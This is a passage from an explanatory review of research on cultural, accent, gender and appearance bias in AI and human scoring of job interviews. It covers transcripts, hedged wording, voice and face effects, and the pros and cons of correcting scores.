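In nearly every comparison, the commercial speech services were significantly more accurate for one group than for the other, though the size of the difference varied between services. The researchers found no meaningful sign that these transcription mistakes had biased the scores. The machine's scores followed the scores it was meant to reproduce about as closely in one group as in the other, and the gap between the groups' averages changed little when the machine did the scoring.

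One likely reason is that such models add up many small cues, so a few misheard words hardly affect the total. If the recogniser transcribed the web designer's "changed the brief" as "changed the grief", the model would lose one word out of 29. The models had also learned from transcripts with the same kinds of mistakes.

This is the best available evidence on speech recognition in interview scoring, and the average effects are reassuringly small. But the test can detect only the bias that a model adds to the scores it learned from. If human raters had already marked down people with unfamiliar accents, a model could reproduce that penalty exactly and still pass. Small average effects could also hide a serious effect on the few candidates whose transcripts are badly garbled.

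The results also may not apply to an LLM following a rubric, which responds to how coherent an answer is. If a transcript records "the client changed the brief" as "the client changed the grief", an LLM might infer the correct word from context, or it might treat the error as a sign of confused thinking.

### Hedged wording

Even a perfect transcript would still contain the candidate's phrasing. Researchers have paid particular attention to hedging, or softening a statement with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" or "it seems".

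For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Julia Kharchenko and co-authors collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and prepared two answers to each, one that hedged and one meant to make the same points without hedging. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers in the required style and checked the results by hand. Seven open models then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Each model ran 20 simulated interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones. In each interview, the model rated answers to ten randomly chosen questions and decided whether the candidate should advance.

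All seven models scored the confident answers higher. The averages were 3.28 for confident answers and 2.61 for hedged ones, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. The article's abstract gives the reduction as 25.6%, but that is roughly how much higher the confident average is than the hedged one. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The article gives the gap for Microsoft's Phi-4 as both 1.03 and 0.53, and only 0.53 is consistent with the overall averages.

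Some of the penalty may be fair, because the paired answers don't always have the same content. For example, when asked how they balance several projects, both candidates talk about prioritising tasks by urgency and impact and keeping track of deadlines, but only the confident one mentions using task management software. A careful human interviewer might prefer the confident answer for that reason alone.

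The benchmark also doesn't show that hedging disadvantages any particular culture. Kharchenko and co-authors focused mainly on gender, and they cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. In a 300-word answer, the difference is about half a hedge. In Rao's regression, the share of hedging words had no significant effect on any score, and the estimates were slightly positive. Hedging is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the Indian and British transcripts.

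People whose first language has no articles, such as Korean or Russian, often leave out "a" and "the" in English. In another experiment, Kharchenko and colleagues removed the articles from the answers, and four of the seven models gave significantly different ratings. The researchers interpret the difference as bias, but they report only p-values, so its size is unclear.

### Tests on 2026 models

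Nobody seems to have used models from 2026 to repeat the comparison of Indian and British interviews. Several studies have tested parts of it, some outside job interviews.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined how LLMs review scientific papers. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions to sound more or less confident, or more like native or non-native academic English, without changing the scientific content. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version.

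All six models gave the higher score to the confident version 1.3 to 7 times as often as to the hedged one. The average difference was modest, from 0.1 to 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but it could still decide whether a paper was accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. The hedged versions were extreme, with about nine times as many hedges as the original papers. Even so, newer models clearly still react to confident wording.

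In the main test, none of the six models scored native and non-native versions of the papers significantly differently. The method could have detected a preference, because GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all strongly favoured the native versions when told to give weight to style. Between a native-sounding but hedged paper and a non-native but confident one, all six models more often scored the confident paper higher. These results are encouraging for candidates who speak English as a second language, but only to a degree, because the non-native versions were grammatical and ready to publish, and few people talk like that in a two-minute answer.

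The results are worse with less polished text. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared emails written by native speakers and learners of Japanese. Native raters scored the learners' emails lower on fluency and also on status and solidarity, two standard measures of how people judge a speaker socially. Six LLMs did the same, although their penalties were smaller overall. Lower fluency scores are expected for learners, but the lower status scores matter more for hiring because they mean that the raters and LLMs judged the person by their language.

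*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested synthetic interview answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each answer in three wordings: standard, conversational and concise. An LLM-based system then recommended advancing the candidate, not advancing them, or deferring the decision. Alsayed added a rule that the three wordings had to get the same recommendation if their content was equivalent. In the final test, with 216 answers, this rule blocked 11 of about 195 recommendations the system would otherwise have made.

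A change of register therefore seldom changed the result. But the same LLM wrote all three wordings, and they described the same events. The experiment did not test cultural differences in which events candidates choose to describe or how they structure the story.

These results may not hold for a different model. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), nine models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families rated ten interview answers, giving 4,600 ratings in total. The models rated answers "leaning hire" 77% of the time and almost never used either end of the five-point scale. For a senior job at Google, GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "leaning no hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated them "leaning hire".

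When a model uses only a small part of the scoring scale, a small penalty for wording will usually leave a candidate's score unchanged but will occasionally lower it by a whole grade. An employer that has checked one version of the model for cultural differences would need to check the next version too.

### Why the source is hard to see

Companies that score text know that it carries traces of a person's background. Sapia, which sells interview software, warns in *Identifying and mitigating ethnicity bias in structured interview responses* that signals of race or ethnicity in language can bias scores unless developers deal with them. A recruiter reading a score may not know that it is biased.

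Rao and co-authors want the software to explain low scores, but explanations help only if they give the real reasons. In Kharchenko's benchmark, the model Command R+ gave a hedged answer about difficult feedback a 2, with the stated reason that it "lacked specificity", and gave a similar answer that sounded confident a 3. Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of 8 out of 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of the confident interviews but only 2 of the hedged ones.

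Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same problem in reviews of scientific papers. The models commented more favourably on the methods, theory and contribution of the confident versions, although the rewriting was designed to leave all of these unchanged. A recruiter who reads that a candidate lacks technical understanding will believe it, with no reason to suspect that the candidate's phrasing affected the assessment, so the explanation makes the score more convincing but no more accurate.

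A model may pick up more of a candidate's background from a transcript than a recruiter does. In Orita and colleagues' study, native raters did not distinguish between learners of Japanese with different first languages, but all six LLMs scored these groups differently. The models may have detected real differences in skill that the raters missed, but they may also have reacted to harmless traces of another language. An employer could find such a pattern by comparing average scores across groups, but not by reading explanations of individual scores one at a time.

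### Delivery that would have helped

Text-only scoring may take away an advantage from candidates whose wording scores badly. Hong Kong applicants may convey through their voices a calm that was missing from their words, and candidates seem more competent when heard than when read. If being heard helps candidates with plain or modest wording more than it helps others, they lose more when only the transcript is scored.

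Rao and co-authors suspect that tone and body language could have widened the gap between their Indian and British candidates. They did not test this, and neither did the other studies of transcripts.

The experiment would be simple to design. Researchers would score the same candidates from their recordings and from accurate human transcripts, with the same rubric, and compare the gap between the groups. With accurate transcripts there is no gap in E, so subtracting one sum from the other leaves

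gap from the recording − gap from the transcript = gap in D

If the score gap between cultural groups is smaller on recordings than on transcripts, the transcripts left out some of the lower-scoring group's strengths. If the gap is larger on recordings, candidates in that group lost points for their delivery, which scoring from transcripts avoids.

The result could differ between scorers, because D is the credit a particular scorer gives. A scorer that uses audio might raise the web designer's score because she stresses "my". If it also lowers her score for her Nigerian accent, she may have been better off with the transcript.

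## What models do when they hear and see the candidate

A model that processes the web designer's speech should detect that she stressed "my" when she said whose idea it was to cut the second page, but it should not let her Nigerian accent affect her score. To test whether models can do both, researchers keep the words the same and change only the voice or the face.

### The same words in different accents

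In the University of Washington study mentioned earlier, presented in October 2026, four audio models rated the same scripts in five accents. The study also used 52 human speakers as a check. American and British accents got the highest scores.

A fixed script is most useful for testing content scores. An employer might have an honest reason to give an accented answer less credit for delivery, for instance if customers would struggle to follow it. No such reason applies to content, because every speaker says the same thing. If the content score changes with the accent, the model is either reacting to the voice or mishearing the words. Researchers can check for mishearing by asking the model to transcribe the answer. If the transcript is correct but the accented answer still scores lower, mishearing is an unlikely explanation.

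This reasoning depends on everyone reading the same script, so that the whole gap in scores comes from delivery. When people answer in their own words, the gap can also come from what they say. Speakers with one accent may have chosen better examples, and a model would be right to score them higher. Unscripted answers are still closer to what employers collect, since people reading aloud seldom hesitate or restart a sentence the way they do in an interview.

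In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) checked for mishearing in a different setting, where speech models give users advice. They took 40 questions from eight everyday situations and used a voice-cloning program to produce each one in six accents, in a male and a female voice, with and without hesitations. Three models each answered all 960 recordings, giving 2,880 replies.

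Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen 3 Omni, transcribed every accent about equally well, getting between 5.8% and 9.1% of the words wrong. Both made the fewest mistakes with Eastern European accents. Yet when the researchers compared replies from all three models, those accents got the least helpful ones. The third model, LFM2-Audio, got 57% of words wrong for Eastern European accents and 15% for Southern British ones. It also gave its least helpful replies to Eastern European accents and its most helpful to Southern British ones. Mishearing could explain much of that difference in helpfulness, although LFM2-Audio sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, which inflates its error rates.

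On a test of 180 recordings, the models named the accent correctly only 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and they nearly always answered "Mainstream US English". Asking a model whether it noticed an accent is therefore a poor way to find out whether the accent affected its answer.

Whether the study found an accent effect at all depended on how the researchers measured it:

| Method | Judge | Result |
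|---|---|---|
| Score each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness | Gemini 3 Flash | No significant accent effect (p = .33) |
| Choose the more helpful of two replies | Gemini 3 Flash | Eastern European accents won 142 comparisons and lost 192 (p = .007) |
| Pick the best and worst of six replies | Gemini 3 Flash | No accent significantly different from US English |
| Pick the best and worst of four replies | 18 people | Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below US English |

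The scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, clustered at 3, which made small differences hard to detect. An audit that compares only each group's average score could miss an effect of this size. However, the p-value of .007 is for the accent that came last out of six, and one of them had to come last. Multiplying it by six to correct for this gives .042, just under the usual threshold of .05.

From the people's choices, the researchers estimated a "worth" π for each accent. The chance that someone prefers the reply given to accent i over the reply given to accent j is then

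π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Eastern European accents had a worth of .114 and US English accents .202, so people would prefer the reply to the Eastern European voice over the reply to the US voice about 36% of the time. Indian accents had the highest worth, .249, so the models did not simply favour native speakers.

The study used one man's voice and one woman's for each accent. The woman's Eastern European voice got the lowest average helpfulness score, 3.15, and the man's scored 0.38 points higher. With so few voices, nobody can tell whether the models reacted to the accent, the combination of accent and sex, or something peculiar to the woman's recording.

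The replies stayed polite. In 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness, neither reply was rated higher. The less helpful replies were mostly shorter and vaguer, with a median of 269 characters for low-rated replies and 517 for high-rated ones. Qwen 3 Omni, the better model, gave only 4 of the 879 replies that scored 1 or 2. A system that conducts interviews as well as scoring them might similarly ask some candidates vaguer follow-up questions, giving them less chance to show what they know, but Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did not test interviews.

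### Why a simulated hiring task showed little bias

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 12 audio models a task much closer to hiring and found far smaller effects. The models heard a recording and, acting as a senior human resources manager, summarized the candidate's competence, style, cultural fit and pay in under 80 words. In four other tasks, they suggested hobbies for the speaker, wrote a story about an imaginary person, assessed a customer in a luxury shop, and cast an actor in a television show.

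A further language model sorted what they wrote into categories, such as "solid mid-level contributor" for competence. The researchers then compared how often each category came up for each group of speakers. With two groups, P₁ and P₂, their measure reduces to

100 × ½ Σ |P₁(v) − P₂(v)|

where the sum runs over all the categories v. This is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change for the two groups to get the same mix. With more than two groups the researchers rescale it, so that 0 still means identical mixes and 100 means that no two groups ever get the same answer. Lin and colleagues describe the highest score in the study, 46 for men and women on hobby suggestions, as meaning that the groups barely overlap. By their own formula, 54% of the answers still overlap.

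These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Task | Men and women | Accent, 406 speakers | Accent, 24 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Luxury shop | 10.6 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Reviewing a candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The low figures for candidate review are weak evidence that the models treat voices equally. The speakers read set texts rather than answering interview questions, so the models had no real evidence of competence. Most models called the candidate mid-level and suggested average pay. Lin and colleagues warn that a model can get a low score by giving everybody nearly the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0 for accent on candidate review in the larger test but 22 on hobby suggestions, so it did respond to differences between the voices when the task allowed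 more varied answers.

Real scoring systems are supposed to tell candidates apart. When a model has a detailed rubric and a genuine answer to score, it has to give a higher or lower score, and the candidate's voice may then affect which one it gives.

Both accent tests are also limited because they used only people who spoke English as a second language. The larger one compared speakers of Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian with one another. If a model had marked all six groups down equally compared with native speakers, the measure would still have been zero. The *VIBE* results are therefore compatible with a study in which American and British accents did better than the others.

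The measure also has no direction, so it can't show which accent a model favours. In the smaller test, where each speaker read 400 sentences, seven of the 12 models still showed statistically significant accent differences on candidate review, even though the average was only 2. All the models were fairly small or cheap, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models now on sale.

*The Model Hears You* (2025) also found that bias depends greatly on the task, in this case bias related to the speaker's sex. Its researchers played GPT-4o the same sentences in 43 synthetic voices, 23 female and 20 male. The bias was large in a test where the model had to follow a guideline that set different maximum salaries for men and women, and each voice said only that the speaker was looking for a job as a software engineer. It was very faint when the model judged whether a student giving a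 final presentation sounded confident.

Judging confidence is much closer to what an interview scorer does. The salary test shows that GPT-4o could work out a speaker's sex from the voice and act on it when instructed to, but not that it would do so unprompted. That ability still matters to an employer, because a careless or malicious instruction about sex can affect scores only if the scorer can tell the speaker's sex.

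### The same voice with different faces

In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on professional remarks in English and Korean, each 20 to 30 seconds long. All the speech was synthetic, with a standard American accent in English and a standard Seoul accent in Korean. Each model first rated the audio alone, then rated the same audio with a computer-generated portrait of a Korean, White or Black person. The people in the portraits all wore the same grey polo shirt and had the same kind of background.

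The result for each clip is the change that the portrait makes:

change = score for sound and picture − score for sound alone

In one task, the models rated how native the speech sounded, from 1 (heavily accented) to 4 (fully native). The table gives the average change for the four Gemini models.

| Model | Speech | Korean face | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | −0.87 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
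| | Korean | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | English | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| | Korean | 0.00 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| | Korean | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | English | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| | Korean | −0.14 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The most striking change, −0.87 in the first row, is equivalent to a Korean face moving 87 of every 100 clips down one level, from "native" to "near-native", with identical sound. Gemini 3 Flash's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of the speech seem to have been less certain to begin with, since a White or Black face raised them by about a quarter of a level.

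Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to expectations about who counts as a native speaker. People in English-speaking countries tend to associate native English with White speakers, and in experiments, some human listeners heard a foreign accent when they saw an Asian face, even if the speech had none. People in Korea expect a native speaker to look Korean, but they often praise a foreigner who speaks the language well. An unexpected face may therefore earn a speaker extra credit in Korean, while it arouses suspicion in English. The researchers think the models have learned both patterns.

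This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's nativeness ratings, but not those of all the other models. Gemini 3 Flash rated Korean speech 0.27 lower when it was paired with a White face, nearly as large a drop as for English speech paired with a Korean face. It seems to have given lower ratings for an unexpected face in both languages. Another possible explanation for the lack of change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's Korean ratings is that it rated practically all the Korean speech as native, whatever the picture. Two small Gemma models and OmniVinci showed no change in either language, probably because they gave every clip the same rating.

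In the other task, the models rated people in professions such as law, finance and medicine for expertise, and people in service and care jobs for warmth, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results for the two strongest models do not follow the pattern for accents.

| Model and rating | Speech | Korean face | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expertise | English | +5.26 | +4.71 | +7.36 |
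| | Korean | +6.15 | +5.91 | +7.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, warmth | English | +3.39 | −12.69 | −3.42 |
| | Korean | −0.49 | −16.80 | −6.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, expertise | English | +2.33 | +2.95 | +6.04 |
| | Korean | +0.29 | +0.46 | +3.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, warmth | English | −0.72 | −6.45 | −3.90 |
| | Korean | −2.41 | −8.64 | −4.38 |

Each model ranks the three faces in the same order in English and Korean on each rating. If the models were giving foreigners credit for speaking good Korean, the White and Black faces should have gained on the Korean face when the language changed from English to Korean. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the White face narrowed the gap in expertise by only about 0.3 points, and the Black face fell back slightly. Changing the language affected which imagined accents the models attributed to the faces much more than it affected their ratings of competence.

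Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated expertise slightly higher for the Korean face than for the White face in English, even though it had wrongly attributed an accent to the Korean face. A wrongly attributed accent therefore doesn't always lower the score for ability. An employer who tests a model for one kind of bias can't assume the result applies to other scores.

White faces in service jobs received the largest penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a White face 16 points lower for warmth than a Korean face paired with the same English recording. A hotel that used the model to score receptionists for warmth could reject candidates with warm voices because of their faces. The hotel would miss this problem if it checked only for bias against minorities.

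Smaller models often gave lower scores when shown a face. Gemma 3n E2B lowered scores by 1 to 10 points, whatever the person's race. With a model like that, a candidate whose camera had failed could score higher than one who appeared on screen. Kim and colleagues also replaced the portraits with random visual noise for some models, and the scores changed in a different way, so the faces themselves had an effect.

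The study has thousands of ratings but only 12 portraits, four for each race. If the White faces happened to look a little colder, that could explain some of the difference in warmth. The models saw a still picture, so the study doesn't test smiles, nods or gestures.

A candidate's face can change how a system transcribes their speech. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa and Niculae (2026) paired different faces with the same audio and measured how accurately two kinds of model, including a Gemini model, transcribed it. Changing the face made transcription worse by up to 4.05 percentage points, or about one more wrong word in every 25. Accuracy differed by gender, by ethnicity and by the two combined. An employer that scores only transcripts should therefore ask whether the speech recogniser uses the video, because if it does, the candidate's appearance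 can affect the score through transcription errors.

Removing the picture does not hide a candidate's identity if the words reveal it. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) compared race and gender cues given in text with the same cues given in pictures, using four open models that judged how polite or offensive an utterance was. Written cues sharply increased the bias. The models were far more likely to call the same utterance very offensive when the text attributed it to a Black person. Judging politeness is different from rating a job answer, but this finding is a reason to remove stated identity from transcripts as well as removing faces.

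### Older models with separate cues

Before models could take in sound and picture directly, developers could see which cues their models used. In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) used video mock interviews in which 511 college students each answered six questions. At least three trained people rated every student for personality, intellect and hireability. The scoring model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used about 7,500 measures of words and phrases, 125 of the voice and 250 of the face and body.

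Booth and colleagues distinguish deficiency, where a score leaves out something relevant, from contamination, where it includes something irrelevant. Either one becomes bias only if it affects some groups more than others. The distinction helps in the argument over what to score, because text-only scoring risks deficiency and multimodal scoring risks contamination. A single model can have both problems, as in their example of a system that learns to judge hireability from the voice and body language of White people alone. It misses the ways other people show competence, which is deficiency, and judges them by White people's habits, which is contamination.

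One test they describe compares the gap between two groups in the model's scores with the gap in the human ratings it was trained on. If men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations in the ratings but 0.5 in the scores, the model has widened the gap. With an older model, a developer can also train separate versions on words, voice and face to see which widens the gap.

The case study tested for gender but not culture. On gender, Booth and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work by Muralidhar and colleagues, whose automated system often rated men substantially higher than women on professional, social and communication skills. Muralidhar's team suspected that the human raters had read the same social cues differently in men and women. A model that copied this bias from its raters would still pass the comparison of gaps. Much of Booth and colleagues' advice is therefore about improving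 the ratings, through diverse panels, training and checks on whether raters agree.

### How people react to accents

Human listeners, the usual alternative to a biased model, react to accents too. Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*. They recruited 522 people in the United States to act as workers. Each took a mathematics test and a verbal test of 15 questions, and read out a short paragraph about their preferred drinks, desserts and colours.

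The researchers then used AI to make two versions of each recording. One kept the worker's pronunciation and intonation but replaced the rest of the voice with a standard one. In the other, the same standard voice read the text in a neutral American accent. A further 1,472 people acted as employers. They saw a short profile, heard one of the versions, predicted the worker's test score, and said how much they would pay to hire the worker. Their own earnings depended on how good these judgements were.

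When employers could hear the accents, they expected workers with a foreign accent to score 0.33 points lower in mathematics (4.6% of the average score) and 0.66 points lower on the verbal test (6.7%). These gaps did not match the real differences between the workers. The mathematics result is more telling because the employers knew that the test needed very little English, and the paragraph about desserts gave them no information about anyone's mathematical ability.

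Employers also offered accented workers 3.5% less pay for mathematics and 7.9% less for verbal skills. In a second experiment, some employers also learned how the worker had done on the test. Among them, the pay gap disappeared for mathematics but was 16% for verbal skills. People seem to trust an accent over better evidence when they judge language skills. This makes interview scoring a hard case, because communication is one of the skills most often scored.

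In mathematics, employers marked down Hispanic and White workers with accents, but the gap between Asian workers with and without accents was much smaller and not statistically significant. A stereotype that Asians are good at mathematics may have offset the effect of the accent, though the experiment can't confirm that.

In *Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia* (2025), 153 listeners rated how employable speakers sounded in clips from recorded conversations. Some speakers had Australian English as their first language and came from Anglo, Cantonese or Lebanese backgrounds, while others spoke Mandarin or Russian as their first language. Background made no difference to the ratings of male speakers, but listeners rated Anglo women the most employable and Russian-speaking women the least. Female listeners rated Mandarin and Russian speakers higher than male listeners did.

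The low ratings for Russian women resemble the finding that speech models gave their least helpful replies to the Eastern European woman's voice. This may be a coincidence, since one of the two results depends on a single voice. But both suggest testing accent and sex together, because a scorer that penalises accents only in women could look nearly unbiased on average.

Enough studies have examined human judgments for Spence and colleagues to publish a meta-analysis of accent in hiring in 2024, which Taveras and colleagues cite. Much less research compares people with models. The human experiments measure predicted test scores, pay offers or employability, while the tests of models use seven-point ratings, mixes of categories or the quality of advice. To determine whether people or models are fairer, researchers would have to give both the same recordings and rubric.

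### The same candidates in words, sound and picture

No study appears to have scored the same candidates from text, audio and video across cultures. Kim and colleagues compare sound alone with sound and picture, but only for invented native speakers. Taveras and colleagues compare a masked accent with an audible one, but with human judges and a text about desserts. The comparison of Indian and British interviews used real answers, but the models received only transcripts.

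In the missing study, researchers would have to ask for separate content and delivery scores in every format, rather than one total, and check whether the content score stays the same when the voice and face are added. The earlier calculations treated a recording's score as credit for wording plus credit for delivery, which assumes that hearing a voice doesn't change the credit for wording. The employers who lowered their expectations of someone's mathematics after hearing an accent show that this assumption can easily fail. If a model does the same, subtracting the transcript gap from the recording gap will attribute to delivery points that the candidate lost on content.

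Neither the six accents in the study of speech models' advice nor the groups in the two *VIBE* accent tests included a Nigerian accent like the web designer's. The strong results for Indian accents in the first *VIBE* test are a reason not to guess how a model would treat hers.

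## Whether scores can be adjusted for culture

Suppose an employer's interview scores average 3.0 for candidates from group A and 2.5 for candidates from group B. Two candidates remain for one job, one from A who scored 3.2 and one from B who scored 2.9.

If the employer leaves the scores alone, the candidate from A wins. If 0.3 of the gap is measurement bias, people from B score 0.3 lower than equally able people from A, and adding 0.3 to the second score produces a tie. If the whole gap is bias, the employer should add 0.5, and the candidate from B wins by 3.4 to 3.2. The right choice depends on how the gap divides:

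0.5 = real difference in ability + measurement bias

This is one equation with two unknowns. More interviews would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise, but they would not show how much of it comes from bias and how much from a difference in ability. The bias could even exceed 0.5 if people from B are more able on average.

### Measuring the work

To divide the gap, an employer needs a measure of job performance other than the interview. It could hire people from both groups with a wide range of scores, then compare the later work of employees who had scored the same. If those from group B do better, the interview probably underrated them.

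In *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) suggest using employees' performance three or five years after hiring. They expect this data to be very hard to get and only large firms to have enough of it. Staff records also leave out people the employer wrongly rejected, so the team suggests checking whether rejected applicants were later promoted elsewhere. But promotion can share the interview's bias if managers promote people who show excitement, so a count of errors would be a safer measure.

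Even a good measure needs careful handling, because interview scores contain random error. People who score above their group's average have usually had some luck, so their real ability is probably a little closer to that average. Suppose that random error accounts for 30% of the variation in scores within each group. Among employees with equal scores, those from B will then be abler than those from A by an average of

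bias − 0.3 × 0.5

If the bias is 0.15, this comes to zero. The employer would see that people with equal scores did equally good work and conclude that the interview was fair, although it had lowered the score of every candidate from B by 0.15 points.

### Raters from the candidate's own culture

Most trained scoring models learn from human ratings, so one way to adjust scores for culture is to change the raters. A calm manner may look confident to a rater from Hong Kong and indifferent to an American one.

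When raters score only candidates from their own culture, scores are hard to compare across cultures. If Hong Kong raters give Hong Kong candidates 3.4 on average and American raters give American candidates 3.1, the Hong Kong candidates may be better or their raters may be more generous. To find out, both panels have to rate some of the same interviews.

Teodorescu and colleagues came close to this design. Their 100 recorded interviews with Indian applicants came from Aspiring Minds, an Indian assessment company that employed two of the five authors. The graders were 926 people in the United States, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, and 1,133 people in India with full-time jobs and experience in human resources. Each grader judged three interviews, as text, sound or video, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to hire the applicant. The company's software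 also scored the interviews for positive emotion, composure and engagement.

In both countries, graders who trusted their feelings, always looked for the best option or thought their own culture superior gave higher grades. Other traits were linked to grades in only one country. More patriotic Americans gave lower grades, and Americans with more authoritarian views gave higher ones. Indian graders who strongly supported women's rights gave lower grades. The paper contradicts itself on whether Americans who were good with numbers graded higher or lower.

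The study therefore shows that a grade depends partly on who gives it, but it doesn't report whether Indian graders were more lenient with Indian applicants than American graders were. Even if it had, culture might not explain the difference, because the two panels also differed in hiring experience. Only 317 of the Indian graders passed the attention checks, although the researchers say this didn't affect the results. The researchers had not yet analysed the text condition, so the study can't show whether hiding the voice and face changed the grades.

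Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that AI corrects several of the graders' biases. They subtracted each human grade from the machine's score and found that the effects of the graders' traits had reversed. But this reversal is a matter of arithmetic. Let H be a grade, T the strength of some trait in the grader, and M the machine's score for the same interview. If

H = a + bT + error

then

M − H = M − a − bT − error

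The graders saw randomly chosen interviews, so the graders' traits were unrelated to M, and the sign in front of b had to change. The sign would have changed even if the software had produced random numbers.

The team's proposed correction has a similar weakness. An employer would find the graders with the least of these traits, treat their grades as nearly unbiased, and take the average difference between the machine's scores and theirs as the machine's bias. This assumes the machine has the same bias towards every candidate, which would shift all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. To correct a cultural bias, the employer would have to repeat the calculation for each group. Even then, graders who do well on a personality questionnaire may still dislike an accent. The researchers call the method preliminary.

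Evidence from other fields suggests that sharing a speaker's background affects some judgements and not others. In the speech-quality tests of *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners rated speakers with their own accent higher for similarity of voice and accent, but did not rate real recordings of that accent as more natural. It also matters which backgrounds a panel includes, because an international panel can still have nobody from the groups that face the strongest accent bias. *Research reveals accent discrimination in hiring* (2022) describes a review of 27 papers in which a team led by the psychologist Jessica Spence found that this bias was strongest against marginalised and minority groups.

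Booth and colleagues recommend diverse panels, but also dropping raters whose scores are far from everyone else's. These recommendations can conflict. If nine raters mistake a calm manner for indifference and the tenth doesn't, the tenth will look like the bad rater. Aspiring Minds removed raters who agreed poorly with the others and differed from them by more than a point on average.

### More varied training data

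*Invisible Filters*, by Rao and co-authors, proposes training models on a wider range of dialects and communication styles but does not test this. Speech recognition would benefit most. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) examined how large organisations had tested their speech models in English since 2021. Only 7 of the 24 families of test material accounted for different varieties of English, so a vendor can report high accuracy without having tested many accents.

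Swain, Maji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, found that the error rates of two popular recognisers varied widely across 26 accent groups. One of the techniques they used to narrow the gaps changes what training tries to minimise. If L is the recogniser's error for one accent group and p is that group's share of the data, ordinary training minimises

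Σ pL

while the alternative minimises the largest L. A group with 1% of the recordings barely affects the sum, but it determines the result of the alternative method if its error is the largest.

This approach suits transcription because there is a right answer, the words the person said, whereas an interview rating has no right answer to check against. If the raters marked down Indian candidates, adding more Indian interviews rated by the same people will train the model to reproduce that penalty more accurately.

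### Rubrics tied to job behaviour

An employer can also change what it scores in everyone's answers. For the imaginary web designer, it could score whether she understood the new brief, changed the plan and met the deadline, instead of whether she "takes ownership". "Cutting the second page was my idea" and "we decided to cut the second page" would then earn the same credit. If the employer needs to know who made the decision, it can ask every candidate directly about their own part. It can also tell everyone to use the story format that interview coaches teach.

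A rubric alone is not enough to stop models from marking down hedged answers. All the models in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* did so despite having a five-point rubric. The rubric covered only general qualities such as clarity and depth. One that lists specific actions might work better, but the study did not test one. Such a list can also miss a good answer that its writers never thought of. If the writers all come from one country, their idea of the right way to handle a difficult client may be as specific to that country as their preferences about smiling.

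### Removing clues to group membership

Many developers try to hide candidates' group membership so that a scorer can't use it to favour one group. This works when only one detail reveals the group. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-format résumés and found that all five favoured women. Removing the name eliminated the effect.

Clues to a person's culture or gender are spread much more widely in an interview. Anonymising the Indian and British transcripts did not close the gap between them. Booth and colleagues left gender out of their model's inputs but kept pitch and other measures of the voice that differ between men and women. The model still widened the gender gap in hireability. Women averaged 0.11 standard deviations above men in the human ratings and 0.37 above in the model's scores. Selecting the top tenth by human rating would have let through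 equal shares of men and women, while selecting by the model's scores would have let through 11% of the women and 8% of the men. With fewer than 200 men in the sample, this is a difference of only about four men.

Dropping every cue that differs between groups would be more thorough, but it could also remove information relevant to the job. Booth and colleagues expect voice measures to contain information about both the group and the job, and the same is probably true of wording. If Americans and Hong Kong Chinese differ in their use of the word "passion", and the word also indicates motivation, a developer who drops it loses the information about motivation along with the cultural difference.

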